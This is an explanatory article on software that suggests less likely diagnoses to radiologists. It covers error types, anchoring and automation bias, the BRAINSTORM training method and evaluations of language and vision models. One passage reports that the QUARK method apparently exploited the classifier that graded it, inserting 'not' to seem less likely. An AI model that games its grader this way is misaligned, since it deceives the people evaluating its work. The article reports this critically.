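# Suggesting less likely diagnoses to radiologists: how the systems work and what they do to the reader

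## Why a radiologist might need another diagnosis to consider

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Some computer systems suggest diagnoses for the radiologist to consider while reading an image. These systems usually list the few most likely diseases, but occasionally they deliberately suggest less likely ones. People who have settled on an answer tend to stop looking for a better one, and suggesting another may get them to look again. Whether this works in radiology depends first on what kinds of mistakes radiologists make.

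### From images to impression

*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) breaks a reading into four steps. The radiologist notices that something may be there (detection), decides that it is abnormal (recognition), works out what type of abnormality it is (discrimination) and arrives at a diagnosis. The written report follows much the same order, with a description of what is visible on the images under "findings" and what the findings probably mean under "impression".

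Different diseases can look alike on imaging, so a radiologist can rarely just look up the impression that fits the findings. Bruno attributes part of the uncertainty in radiology to the limited diagnostic power of the imaging techniques in *256 Shades of gray*. Sometimes only a pathologist examining tissue can tell two tumors apart. The radiologist therefore draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The list helps the treating doctor choose the next test and keeps a dangerous disease under consideration even when a harmless explanation is more likely.

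*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the right disease was missing from the list of diagnoses considered. A 17-year-old boy had an MRI scan for headaches. The radiologist saw a round mass in the right side of the brain and called it a cavernous malformation, a cluster of abnormal small blood vessels. A later angiogram, an image of the arteries, showed that it was a partly clotted aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. The radiologist had overlooked nothing on the scan but had misinterpreted the mass.

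### Errors of seeing and errors of judging

Researchers call the boy's case a cognitive error, or interpretation error, in which the reader sees the abnormality but misjudges what it means. In a perceptual error, the reader doesn't report the abnormality, although others can see it on the images afterwards. Patel and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old woman whose brain MRI for multiple sclerosis also showed an aneurysm of the carotid artery, which no one reported until her next scan.

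Perceptual errors are much more common than cognitive ones. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and cognitive errors at 20–40%. Patel and colleagues collected 254 errors at one academic hospital over 19 months and classed 190 (74.8%) as perceptual and 64 (25.2%) as interpretive. The newest figures, from *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026), are similar. The study compared 993 overnight CT and MRI reports by trainees with the consultants' final versions and found 56 discrepancies serious enough to affect treatment, of which 45 were missed findings and 11 were misinterpretations.

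Published estimates of how often radiologists err overall differ by a factor of about ten. In 1959, the radiologist L. H. Garland reported that readers erred on 32% of abnormal chest X-rays, but on only 3–4% of all the films in a day's work, normal ones included (Busby, Courtier and Glastonbury, *Bias in Radiology*, 2018). Brady gives similar figures for the decades since, with error rates of 3–5% in daily practice and about 30% in retrospective studies.

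These numbers are consistent because most of the errors are misses, and a reader can only miss an abnormality where there is one. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 films are abnormal, and that a reader gets 32% of those wrong and all of the normal ones right. The same reader then makes about 38 errors, an error rate of 32% on the abnormal films and 3.8% on all films.

The measured error rate also depends on how hard anyone looks for errors. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted 2.36 errors per 1,000 examinations in a hospital's quality database, but they warn that their methods caught only a fraction of the actual errors. Second readings turn up far more disagreement. Brady describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They differed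 in a major way from their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. Some of that disagreement is surely error, but some arises because radiologists can reasonably interpret the same scan differently, which is why a differential diagnosis is necessary.

### What a suggested diagnosis cannot reach

A system that bases its suggestions on the radiologist's written findings cannot catch most perceptual errors, because an abnormality the radiologist never saw is not in its input. Waite and colleagues make the same point about human knowledge, which cannot help with a lesion that nobody noticed. Software that checks finished reports also has this limit. The error types listed in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) include contradictions and omissions within the text, but not anything missing from the whole report.

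The line between perceptual errors and misjudgments is slightly blurred. Eye-tracking researchers divide missed lesions into three groups. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly, for less than roughly half a second to a second. In a decision error, the reader looks long enough to take in the lesion but dismisses it. Without an eye tracker, all three count as perceptual, as Waite and colleagues note. But a decision error is a misjudgment, and a well-chosen suggestion might reverse it. A suggestion could also send the reader back to the images to look for something specific, and a system that works from the images may pick up what the reader missed.

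Patel and colleagues' category of cognitive errors also includes some that suggesting another diagnosis would not obviously correct, such as misjudging how severe a disease is or mistaking normal anatomy for an abnormality. But much of the category consists of missing diagnoses, which a suggestion could supply. Final proof of the diagnosis was often lacking, so the two neuroradiologists who judged the cases looked mainly for diagnoses that should have been in the report but were not.

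If 3–5% of readings contain an error and 20–40% of errors are cognitive, then 0.6–2% of readings contain a cognitive error, which is a rough ceiling on the share that a suggested diagnosis could correct. Dean and colleagues found 11 misinterpretations in 993 reports, or 1.1%. The proportion of errors that are interpretive also varies. In Patel and colleagues' sample, the odds that an error was interpretive were about twice as high on MRI as on CT, and about twice as high for neuroradiologists with five years' experience or less as for those with more. The researchers added the experience comparison after their main analysis had found no clear link with experience. For infectious, inflammatory and autoimmune diseases, 52% of the errors were interpretive, against less than 30% for every other group of diseases. These are proportions among errors, so they don't show that junior readers err more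 often, but they do suggest where a second diagnosis would help most.

### How a reader gets stuck on one diagnosis

Psychologists have named dozens of biases that affect judgment. Three of them involve a radiologist settling on a diagnosis too early or holding on to it too long.

*Premature closure* means that the reader stops considering other diagnoses once one seems to fit. Busby and colleagues call it the most common cognitive error in clinical medicine. They describe a feverish 17-year-old diagnosed with pneumonia from a CT scan. No one considered tuberculosis, and no one at first noticed the eroded ribs that pointed to it.

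*Confirmation bias* means looking for evidence that supports the diagnosis one already has and neglecting evidence that would test it. In another of Busby and colleagues' cases, a radiologist suspected cancer in the shin of a toddler who had stopped walking. The radiologist pursued that diagnosis through an MRI scan and a biopsy, which showed a healing fracture.

*Anchoring on the first impression* means that a radiologist lets an early diagnosis influence the final one too much, even as contrary information comes in. The first impression may also come from an old report. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) shows a mammogram with calcium deposits that a radiologist read as benign in 2015. It took until 2020 for a different radiologist to describe them as suspicious and slowly increasing. The woman turned out to have an early form of breast cancer.

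All of these errors were labelled in hindsight by someone who knew the outcome, and nobody recorded what the radiologist was thinking at the time. The record would look the same whether the radiologist had never learned that tuberculosis can erode ribs or had settled on a diagnosis too early. The difference matters because both causes may be equally important. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that gaps in knowledge and cognitive biases contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that training doctors to resist bias has had inconsistent results.

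Computer advice brings two further problems. *Anchoring on AI output* means that the reader's final judgment moves toward whatever the system showed, whether or not it was right. For example, a radiologist torn between an abscess and a tumor reports a tumor because it was listed first on the screen. *Automation bias* is narrower and always harmful, because the reader accepts a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence or their own correct judgment. For example, a radiologist who correctly judged a breast lesion benign orders a biopsy because the software marked it as suspicious. Researchers have produced this effect experimentally in mammography. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, advise radiologists to form their own impression before they look at the computer's.

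### Two hypotheses about naming an alternative

The case for suggesting diagnoses starts from advice that radiologists already give one another. Busby and colleagues recommend drawing up a broad differential and then narrowing it deliberately to avoid premature closure, and asking "What else could this be?" to avoid anchoring. But a radiologist who is stuck on one diagnosis may struggle to think of another. In *Less Likely Brainstorming*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2023) propose giving the question to a language model, a program that writes text. They trained it to produce less likely diagnoses from the findings of brain MRI reports, and they compare its role to that of a devil's advocate. They hypothesize that naming a neglected diagnosis corrects cognitive errors. A list of the most probable diseases may do little for a reader who has already thought of them, so they aimed for the ones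 that the reader would probably skip.

If Sánchez is right about knowledge gaps, a second argument supports the hypothesis. The name of a disease can help an unbiased reader who hadn't thought of it or didn't know it could look like this.

"Less likely" has two senses in Tang and colleagues' work. In the first, the diagnosis is plausible but not among the top candidates. The boy's aneurysm would have been one of these, because it was a possible explanation of a round mass in the brain but less likely than the diagnosis the radiologist chose. In the second, the findings rule the diagnosis out, but it would become possible if some detail were different. For example, a report of a brain lesion might include the words "no restricted diffusion". Restricted diffusion is an MRI sign typical of a fresh stroke, so its absence is strong evidence against one. Suggesting a stroke would be wrong on the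 evidence as written, but it could still be useful because it directs attention to the one observation that rules stroke out, which could be mistaken.

In both senses, the likelihood is a human expert's estimate and is unrelated to the program's own probabilities. A language model asked for an unlikely diagnosis can assign a very high probability to "stroke" as the next word.

The rival hypothesis is that a suggestion replaces one anchor with another. In classic demonstrations of anchoring, the anchor comes from outside. Busby and colleagues give the example of people who are asked whether the Golden Gate Bridge is longer or shorter than 2,500 meters, and then asked for its exact length. Their estimates cluster around 2,500, whether or not that figure is close to the true length. A disease name on a screen might work the same way. Sánchez describes a pattern of reliance in which the system's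 output anchors the clinician's judgment and the clinician defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents this as one end of a continuum, not as something researchers have measured.

Radiologists may also be influenced by each other's conclusions. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of second readings, in which the two readings differed in a major way in 12.1% of cases when the second reader had not seen the first report and in 2.0% when they had. The two figures come from different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain part of the gap. But a sixfold drop is about what one would expect if people find it hard to disagree with a conclusion they have already seen.

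Both hypotheses can be true of the same radiologist, because a suggestion can correct a wrong first impression of one patient and undermine a right one of the next. The overall effect depends on how often each happens and how serious the errors are. Everyday practice gives reason for caution, since most reports have no serious error to correct. If a system had shown an alternative diagnosis on every one of Dean and colleagues' 993 reports and led the trainees to correct 6 of their 11 misinterpretations, that would be an impressive result. But just 6 new, equally serious errors among the 937 reports that had no serious discrepancy would cancel the benefit.

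## Training a language model to write less likely diagnoses

Ordinary training makes a language model good at writing probable answers, so getting it to write relevant but less likely ones takes more work. In July 2023, Tang and colleagues published a method for this called BRAINSTORM. The program takes the findings of a brain MRI report and an indicator set to either "likely" or "less likely", and writes an interpretation to match. If the findings report no restricted diffusion and the indicator is "less likely", a good answer would be "infarct", which here means a fresh stroke.

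Tang and colleagues took the obvious approach and trained a model only on less likely answers, in their case about everyday stories. Nearly half of the model's answers were still likely. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training caused this, and that likely answers may be easier to generate.

### Mining old reports for examples

The method needs thousands of findings, each paired with a diagnosis labelled likely or less likely. Radiologists hedge so often that their reports already contain these labels, in phrases such as "consistent with", "may represent" and "less likely considerations would include". Tang and colleagues searched brain MRI reports from one academic medical center for these phrases and split the text at each one. When a phrase signalled a likely diagnosis, they took the rest of the sentence as the diagnosis and the words before the phrase, plus the six preceding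 sentences, as the findings. A less likely diagnosis could come before or after its phrase, depending on the radiologist's wording.

A report might contain the sentence "Ring-enhancing mass in the left frontal lobe, most consistent with a high-grade glioma" (a fast-growing brain tumor). Cutting the sentence just before the diagnosis turns it into a training example in which the model receives the description of the mass and has to write "a high-grade glioma".

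The researchers then merged dozens of phrases into seven indicators, so that the model would encounter each one often enough. Three mark a likely diagnosis ("could represent", for example) and four a less likely one ("makes it unlikely to be"). The researchers also assigned each indicator an opposite, for use later in training. Some of the merging was crude. "Is not related to" became "cannot exclude", although radiologists use the first to dismiss a diagnosis and the second to leave it open.

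This process produced 10,097 training examples of likely diagnoses, but only 1,005 of less likely ones. Collecting the phrases would be easier today. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), a large language model extracted the hedging phrases from a set of reports for about one dollar. The paper lists 42 phrases that each occurred more than ten times.

The training examples include only diagnoses that a radiologist considered, since anyone who writes that an infarct is unlikely has thought of an infarct. The system is supposed to suggest diagnoses that a reader would overlook, and more data would not fix this basic mismatch. The approach might still work, because one radiologist may mention a diagnosis that another would miss. But examples collected this way are likely to lean toward the obvious, and a neurologist's ratings later confirmed that they do.

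### The three parts of the loss

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the loss, a score that is high when the output is bad. BRAINSTORM's loss has three parts.

The first is the standard one, maximum likelihood. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is low if the words that the radiologist actually wrote have high probabilities:

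maximum-likelihood loss = −Σ log P(next word | findings, indicator, words so far)

If the model gives "acute" a probability of 0.5 and then "infarct" a probability of 0.8, the loss for the phrase is −log(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.92.

This formula doesn't force the model to make much use of the indicator, because the findings alone predict the next diagnosis fairly well. A model that has learned to associate restricted diffusion with strokes can achieve a fairly low loss while treating "could represent" and "makes it unlikely to be" almost the same.

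The second part, the margin loss, targets this problem. The researchers take a diagnosis from the data, swap the indicator for its opposite and compare the two probabilities that the model gives the diagnosis. The probability with the right indicator should be higher by at least a margin, m:

margin loss = max(0, P(diagnosis | findings, wrong indicator) − P(diagnosis | findings, right indicator) + m)

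Suppose the model gives "infarct" a probability of 0.35 with the right indicator and 0.30 with the wrong one, and the margin is 0.10. The loss is 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.05, which is above zero because the gap between the two probabilities is smaller than the margin. Once the gap reaches 0.10, this loss is zero and no longer affects training on that example.

Tang and colleagues used a much smaller margin, 0.005, and applied it to the logarithms of the probabilities. The right indicator therefore only has to make the diagnosis about half a percent more probable than the wrong one does, so 0.35 against 0.30 would pass easily. They gave the margin loss ten times the weight of the other two parts, so it strongly affects training, but only until the model distinguishes the two indicators by this small margin.

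The third part uses contrastive learning. A language model represents each text as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in space. Contrastive learning moves matching texts closer together and non-matching texts further apart. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) used it to train a model to recognize sentences with similar meanings. For each sentence, the other sentences in the same training batch served as "negatives", the texts to push away.

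BRAINSTORM trains the model to bring the input (findings plus indicator) close to its matching diagnosis and move it away from the other diagnoses in the batch, which are used as negatives. But random negatives don't teach a text-generating model much. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation* (2020) points out that they are so different from the right answer that the model can tell them apart from the start.

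*CoNT* (An, Feng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of negative examples matters in translation from Romanian to English, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. A small model trained with maximum likelihood alone scored 28.21. Adding contrastive learning with random negatives lowered the score to 27.79, but also using the model's own imperfect translations as negatives raised it to 29.64. The score reached 30.91 with a loss that took account of how bad each negative was and a matching change in how the model chose its final translation.

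A useful negative is therefore nearly right, and is called a hard negative. BRAINSTORM uses the opposite answer for the same findings. If the indicator is "less likely", the likely diagnosis is the hard negative, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues had similarly paired each sentence with one that contradicted it, which raised their score on a sentence-similarity test from 84.9 to 86.2.

The full formula is:

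similarity loss = −log( e^a / (e^a + 10 × e^b + Σ e^c) )

Here a is the input's similarity to the correct diagnosis, b is its similarity to the hard negative, and c is its similarity to each of the other diagnoses in the batch. Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, divided by a constant called the temperature. The factor of 10 is the extra weight that Tang and colleagues gave the hard negative. They mention it only in words, but *JCSE* (2023), a study of Japanese sentences, has a formula with a weight in the same place.

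In a batch of three diagnoses, the correct one might score 2, the hard negative 1 and an unrelated one 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Without the extra weight, the loss is −log(7.39 / 11.11) = 0.41. The extra weight multiplies the hard negative's exponential by 10, to about 27.18, which raises the loss to −log(7.39 / 35.57) = 1.57.

The weight also changes which corrections reduce the loss most. Lowering the unrelated diagnosis's score by two points reduces the weighted loss only from 1.57 to 1.55, while lowering the hard negative's score by the same amount reduces it to 0.49. Training therefore concentrates on the method's purpose, which is to distinguish the likely diagnosis from the less likely one for the same findings.

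### Why the MRI version is different

Tang and colleagues could not use this third part of the loss on the MRI reports, the data they had designed the method for.

The loss requires a likely and a less likely diagnosis for the same findings, but cutting the report text at a hedging phrase leaves only one diagnosis in each example.

The missing half was difficult to invent. Tang and colleagues give the example of a report in which the lack of restricted diffusion "makes it less likely to be" some disease. Changing those words to "could represent" produces a sentence unlike anything in the reports, and the models behaved unreliably on such sentences. The margin loss also relies on much the same swap for the MRI data, so a model could satisfy it by reacting to the odd wording instead of learning what the indicator means.

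For the MRI data, the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with a simpler term:

substitute loss = similarity(findings + indicator, findings + opposite indicator)

Reducing it pushes apart the model's representations of the same findings under the two settings. This doesn't require a second diagnosis, but it also doesn't show the model which diagnosis goes with which setting.

### Tests on everyday stories

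Tang and colleagues could test the complete method on two collections of everyday stories, ART and E-CARE, which did have the necessary pairs. In ART, the model reads about two events and writes what might have happened in between. In E-CARE, it writes a cause or an effect of a single event. For "Tom goes to the gym every day", a likely effect is that he gets fitter, and a less likely one is that he gets a promotion from a manager who saw him there.

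A separate program, a classifier, labeled each answer as likely or less likely. Its labels matched the human labels 85% of the time on ART and 80% on E-CARE. The table gives the share of answers that it labeled less likely.

| Training method | ART | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, less likely examples only | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, both kinds of examples | 54.1% | 54.5% |
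| BRAINSTORM | 79.4% | 58.1% |
| BRAINSTORM without the margin loss | 69.3% | 54.6% |
| BRAINSTORM without the similarity loss | 58.2% | 53.2% |
| BRAINSTORM with the substitute loss | 58.3% | 55.1% |
| QUARK | 85.9% | 68.2% |

BRAINSTORM did much better than ordinary training on ART and slightly better on E-CARE. Most of the improvement on ART came from the contrastive similarity loss, since removing it lowered the score by 21 percentage points, while removing the margin loss lowered it by 10. The substitute similarity loss made almost no difference on ART, where the model scored 58.3% with it and 58.2% with no similarity loss. The MRI version had to use the substitute, so it may have gained little from it too.

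QUARK, a rival method from 2022, scored highest on both collections. It trains a model by rewarding outputs that a classifier rates highly, and Tang and colleagues used the same classifier to grade the results. They suspected that QUARK had learned to exploit it. Of 100 QUARK answers on ART, 43 contained "didn't" or "not", compared with 10 for BRAINSTORM. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a statement less likely, but it gives the reader nothing new to consider.

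The researchers also tried two methods that adjust the word probabilities while the model writes, without changing its training. One, contrastive decoding, favors words that get a higher probability from a model trained on less likely answers than from a model trained on likely ones. On E-CARE it raised the share for the less-likely-only model from 52.6% to 63.4%, which is higher than BRAINSTORM's. But the text became less fluent. Its perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 84.8 to 107.3, compared with 69.2 for BRAINSTORM.

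Human raters judged all the methods less favorably. They sorted answers to 100 examples from each collection into five categories: likely, less likely, contradictory (impossible given the story), repetitive and irrelevant. On ART, they rated 42.3% of the less-likely-only model's answers as likely, and 20.9% of BRAINSTORM's. Both figures are close to the classifier's. But contradictory answers made up for most of this drop, rising from 22.7% to 41.3%. The share of less likely answers, which the method was supposed to increase, rose from 15.2% to 20.2%.

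One of the ART stories is an example of this. Riley goes to the store with her mother, and the next day she wears her cowboy boots to school. The less-likely-only model wrote that Riley's mother bought her the boots, which is the obvious explanation. BRAINSTORM wrote that Riley bought a pair for her mother, which is less likely but does little to explain why Riley wore boots to school.

On E-CARE, the less likely share rose from 15.6% to 20.1%, but the likely share did not fall. The raters also found the categories hard to apply, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.45 on ART and 0.35 on E-CARE. The classifier measured a large improvement on ART, but the improvement was about five percentage points when people counted only the answers that Tang and colleagues wanted.

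### What a neurologist thought of the diagnoses

For the MRI version, Tang and colleagues had a neurologist rate 480 suggested diagnoses. They picked 30 sets of findings that called for a less likely diagnosis. For each set, three models wrote five suggestions apiece, and the original report supplied one more. The neurologist rated the suggestions in random order without knowing which came from the reports.

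In all the findings, the absence of some sign made a disease unlikely, so the test covered only the second sense of "less likely", a diagnosis that the findings make improbable. It did not cover diagnoses like the boy's aneurysm, which fitted the findings but was not the first to come to mind.

The neurologist first decided whether each suggestion was relevant and less likely, relevant but likely, or irrelevant. One model, for example, listed a small subdural hematoma, a bleed under the brain's outer covering, as unlikely because a fluid collection didn't show restricted diffusion. These bleeds don't normally show restricted diffusion, so its absence doesn't make one less likely. The neurologist then graded the relevant and less likely suggestions by how obvious they were. "High match" meant the five diagnoses that best fitted the statement, "medium match" meant sensible ones further down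 the list, and "low match" meant diseases too rare to be worth mentioning.

| Source of the suggestions | High match | Medium match | Low match | All less likely | Likely | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, less likely examples only | 40.7% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 76.6% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Maximum likelihood, both kinds of examples | 50.0% | 22.1% | 13.3% | 85.4% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
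| BRAINSTORM, MRI version | 42.0% | 32.6% | 8.7% | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Original reports | 76.7% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 93.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

BRAINSTORM was no better than plain training on both kinds of examples at producing relevant, less likely diagnoses (83.3% against 85.4%). Plain training was already good at this, perhaps because a phrase like "makes it unlikely to be" is a much clearer cue than anything in the everyday stories. Including the 10,097 likely examples in training also helped, probably because 1,005 examples are too few to learn which diseases are relevant to which findings.

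BRAINSTORM changed the kind of diagnosis the model wrote. Medium matches rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, while high and low matches became less common. Tang and colleagues regard the medium matches as the "outside-the-box" suggestions they wanted, which is reasonable. A radiologist rarely needs to be told that a stroke is unlikely without restricted diffusion, and suggesting a disease that almost nobody has wastes time. The original reports contained mostly high matches, as one would expect of remarks that radiologists chose to write down.

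The shift amounts to about 16 more medium matches among 150 suggestions. If the suggestions were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But five came from each of 30 findings, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. The findings also came from the validation set, which researchers normally use for tuning a model, because the MRI data had no separate test set.

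The models also invented findings, which is a more practical problem. The neurologist found invented findings in 33.3% of BRAINSTORM's suggestions, 30.0% of those from plain training on both kinds of examples and 23.3% of those from the less-likely-only model. A typical suggestion was an acute infarction, "although this is limited by the presence of contrast enhancement", when the findings did not mention contrast enhancement. The way the researchers mined the data may have encouraged this, because the model received about seven sentences of a report, while the radiologist who wrote the answer had seen the whole scan and could refer to anything on it. The original answers also contained apparent inventions in 6.6% of cases.

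The invented part usually came after the diagnosis, so Tang and colleagues think a simple rule could remove most of it. Any real system would need such a rule, because radiologists who see a false description with a third of the suggestions will either waste time checking them or stop reading them.

One neurologist gave all of these ratings, and the reports came from one hospital. Another specialist might disagree about which diagnoses are obvious, and another hospital's radiologists might hedge differently. The researchers acknowledge both limits and say that the method is not ready for clinical use. They also never showed the suggestions to a radiologist who was reading a case. Nobody knows how often a radiologist would have overlooked a medium match, which is a diagnosis the neurologist considered less obvious, or how often seeing it would have led them to correct a wrong impression.

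### Newer and larger models

BRAINSTORM is built on BART, a 2020 language model with about 400 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). For the MRI reports, Tang and colleagues used a version of BART with extra training on biomedical text, and they trained it in a little over an hour on one graphics card. Language models have since become much larger, and size matters a lot for this kind of input.

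Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, gave ten LLMs the findings of 4,293 brain MRI reports from three hospitals to diagnose from. The best, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), got every diagnosis right for 87.1% of patients with one answer allowed per abnormality and for 97.6% with three. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for only about 30%, and even those are some 20 times the size of BART.

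These figures don't show how BRAINSTORM would have done, because it had special training for its task and the ten LLMs worked from instructions alone. DeepSeek-R1 also had advantages that BRAINSTORM lacked, namely findings in a structured format and information about the patient. From the original free text alone, its single-answer accuracy was 72.0%. Above all, Wang and colleagues tested the most likely diagnoses, which is a different task. (They also tested how radiologists performed with the model's help, which belongs with the other reader studies.)

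Still, if three likely diagnoses include the right one 97.6% of the time, less likely brainstorming can rarely supply the right diagnosis. The figure is this high partly because Wang and colleagues used only 15 broad disease categories. "Brain tumor" was a single category, whereas a radiologist has to say which tumor, and the right one could easily be further down the list. A less likely diagnosis may also be useful without being correct, if it makes the reader check the observation that rules it out. An accuracy score doesn't measure either of these possible benefits.

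Later research building on the idea of unlikely answers does not seem to have returned to radiology. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023), which cites BRAINSTORM as related work, reverses the task by starting from an unlikely outcome and collecting explanations that would make it likely. In one medical example, someone develops itchy welts after trying a massage chair, and the explanation is a rare allergy to vibration. A radiology version would describe what else would have to be true for an unlikely diagnosis to be right, which might be more useful to a reader than the disease's name alone. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) extends this work to uncommon situations that involve real images as well as text.

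Zhao and colleagues also needed unlikely outcomes as a starting point, and they got many of them by showing GPT-4, a large model of the time, six examples and asking for more. In their final collection, 74.1% of these outcomes had a likelihood rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. This figure overstates how well the method worked, because GPT-4 did the rating and the researchers had already removed the outcomes it rated 4 or 5. The figure is also not comparable with BRAINSTORM's 79.4% on ART. Still, it suggests that a large model can do much of the work of producing unlikely outcomes when prompted, without a specially designed loss.

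Newer prompting techniques also aim to bring out answers that a model would otherwise rarely give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for a complete list. Either technique would be an obvious alternative to BRAINSTORM, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of BRAINSTORM with a current LLM on the same MRI findings.

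## Other ways to produce alternatives, and what each is given to work from

BRAINSTORM works from findings a radiologist has already written. Other designs start from the images, past cases or a table of probabilities, and some need no special training. The input limits which of the reader's errors a suggestion can correct.

### Asking a language model about the findings

The simplest design is to give an LLM the findings, usually with the patient's age and sex, and ask for the most likely diagnoses in order. The model writes its list from associations between descriptions and diseases in its training data, without calculating a probability for each disease and sorting them. If a user asks for percentages, the model produces them the same way, so a disease marked "20%" may not be present in one out of five such cases.

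*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of input on 301 patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after surgery. Three LLMs (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) each gave one diagnosis per patient, which the researchers compared with the radiologists' original reports.

| Organ | LLMs, findings and basic patient details | LLMs, with complaint or history and lab results added | Radiologists |
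|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 64.4–68.3% | 72.3–76.2% | 81.2% |
| Lung | 68.5–75.0% | 69.6–71.7% | 87.0% |
| Breast | 64.8–67.6% | 63.9–65.7% | 60.2% |

Adding information produced no statistically significant changes after correction for multiple comparisons. The scoring favored the models on breast cases because it counted a radiologist's report as wrong if it gave only a risk category without naming a disease.

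The LLMs were usually somewhat less accurate than the people whose descriptions they worked from. They could still be useful as a second opinion if they correctly diagnosed patients whom the radiologists misdiagnosed, but overall accuracy doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Giving the model the images

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It converts each image into lists of numbers, processes them together with the prompt and writes an answer. How often it would catch a lesion that the radiologist overlooked depends on how well it interprets images, and that ability has changed quickly.

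For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images, each with one unambiguous diagnosis. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five models, 30%. Two months after publishing these results, the group tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the same images. They reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that it scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

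The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, came out in 2026 and compared 16 models on 200 cases. It also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

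The best general-purpose models are therefore approaching radiologists at naming the disease in a hard image, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. This is a serious weakness in a system that suggests alternatives, because the radiologist has to decide which ones to take seriously. The original RadLE also excluded cases with a broad differential and asked for a single diagnosis, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model can list alternatives.

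Suh, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Diagnostic Reasoning of Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models for three diagnoses in each of 401 neuroradiology quizzes. The most successful model included the right diagnosis in 49.4% of its lists but put it first in only 27.2%, so the two extra diagnoses added 22 percentage points. Two neuroradiologists, who also gave three diagnoses per quiz, scored 68.3% and 80.3%.

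These models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely do better. But the study also showed that the models relied heavily on the accompanying text, a problem that has not gone away. The best score was 61.0% on quizzes with a clinical history and 25.0% on those without. Similarly, on the Japanese radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the question text alone and only 72% with the images added, as AuntMinnie reported in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

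In the more recent *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer compares its own radiology model with three general-purpose ones. Given only a chest X-ray, all three misdiagnosed a patient's lung metastases as pneumonia or COVID-19. With the clinical history added, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the metastases, while GPT-5.4 still answered pneumonia. Because a developer picks examples that favor its product, this one doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a correct answer may depend more on the history than on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes the same point about a larger set of models.

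Average scores can also hide a model's complete failure to detect one disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on seven chest findings, with 432 positive cases of each. HuatuoGPT and Qwen detected none of the cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be an emergency. Lingshu detected 67% of them and MedGemma 38%. MedGemma detected 94.7% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial loss of air from the lung, but also reported it in about 68% of the patients who didn't have it.

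Neither model would produce a useful list of alternatives, because HuatuoGPT would never suggest pneumothorax and MedGemma would suggest atelectasis so often that readers would learn to ignore the suggestion.

A model's answer may also change when the same evidence is presented differently. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested whether models could tell glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, from a metastasis on contrast-enhanced MRI. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 80.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 72.2%, though random guessing between the two diagnoses would be right about half the time. The paper also warns that such figures may hide unstable diagnoses.

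### Ranking disease names by their similarity to the image

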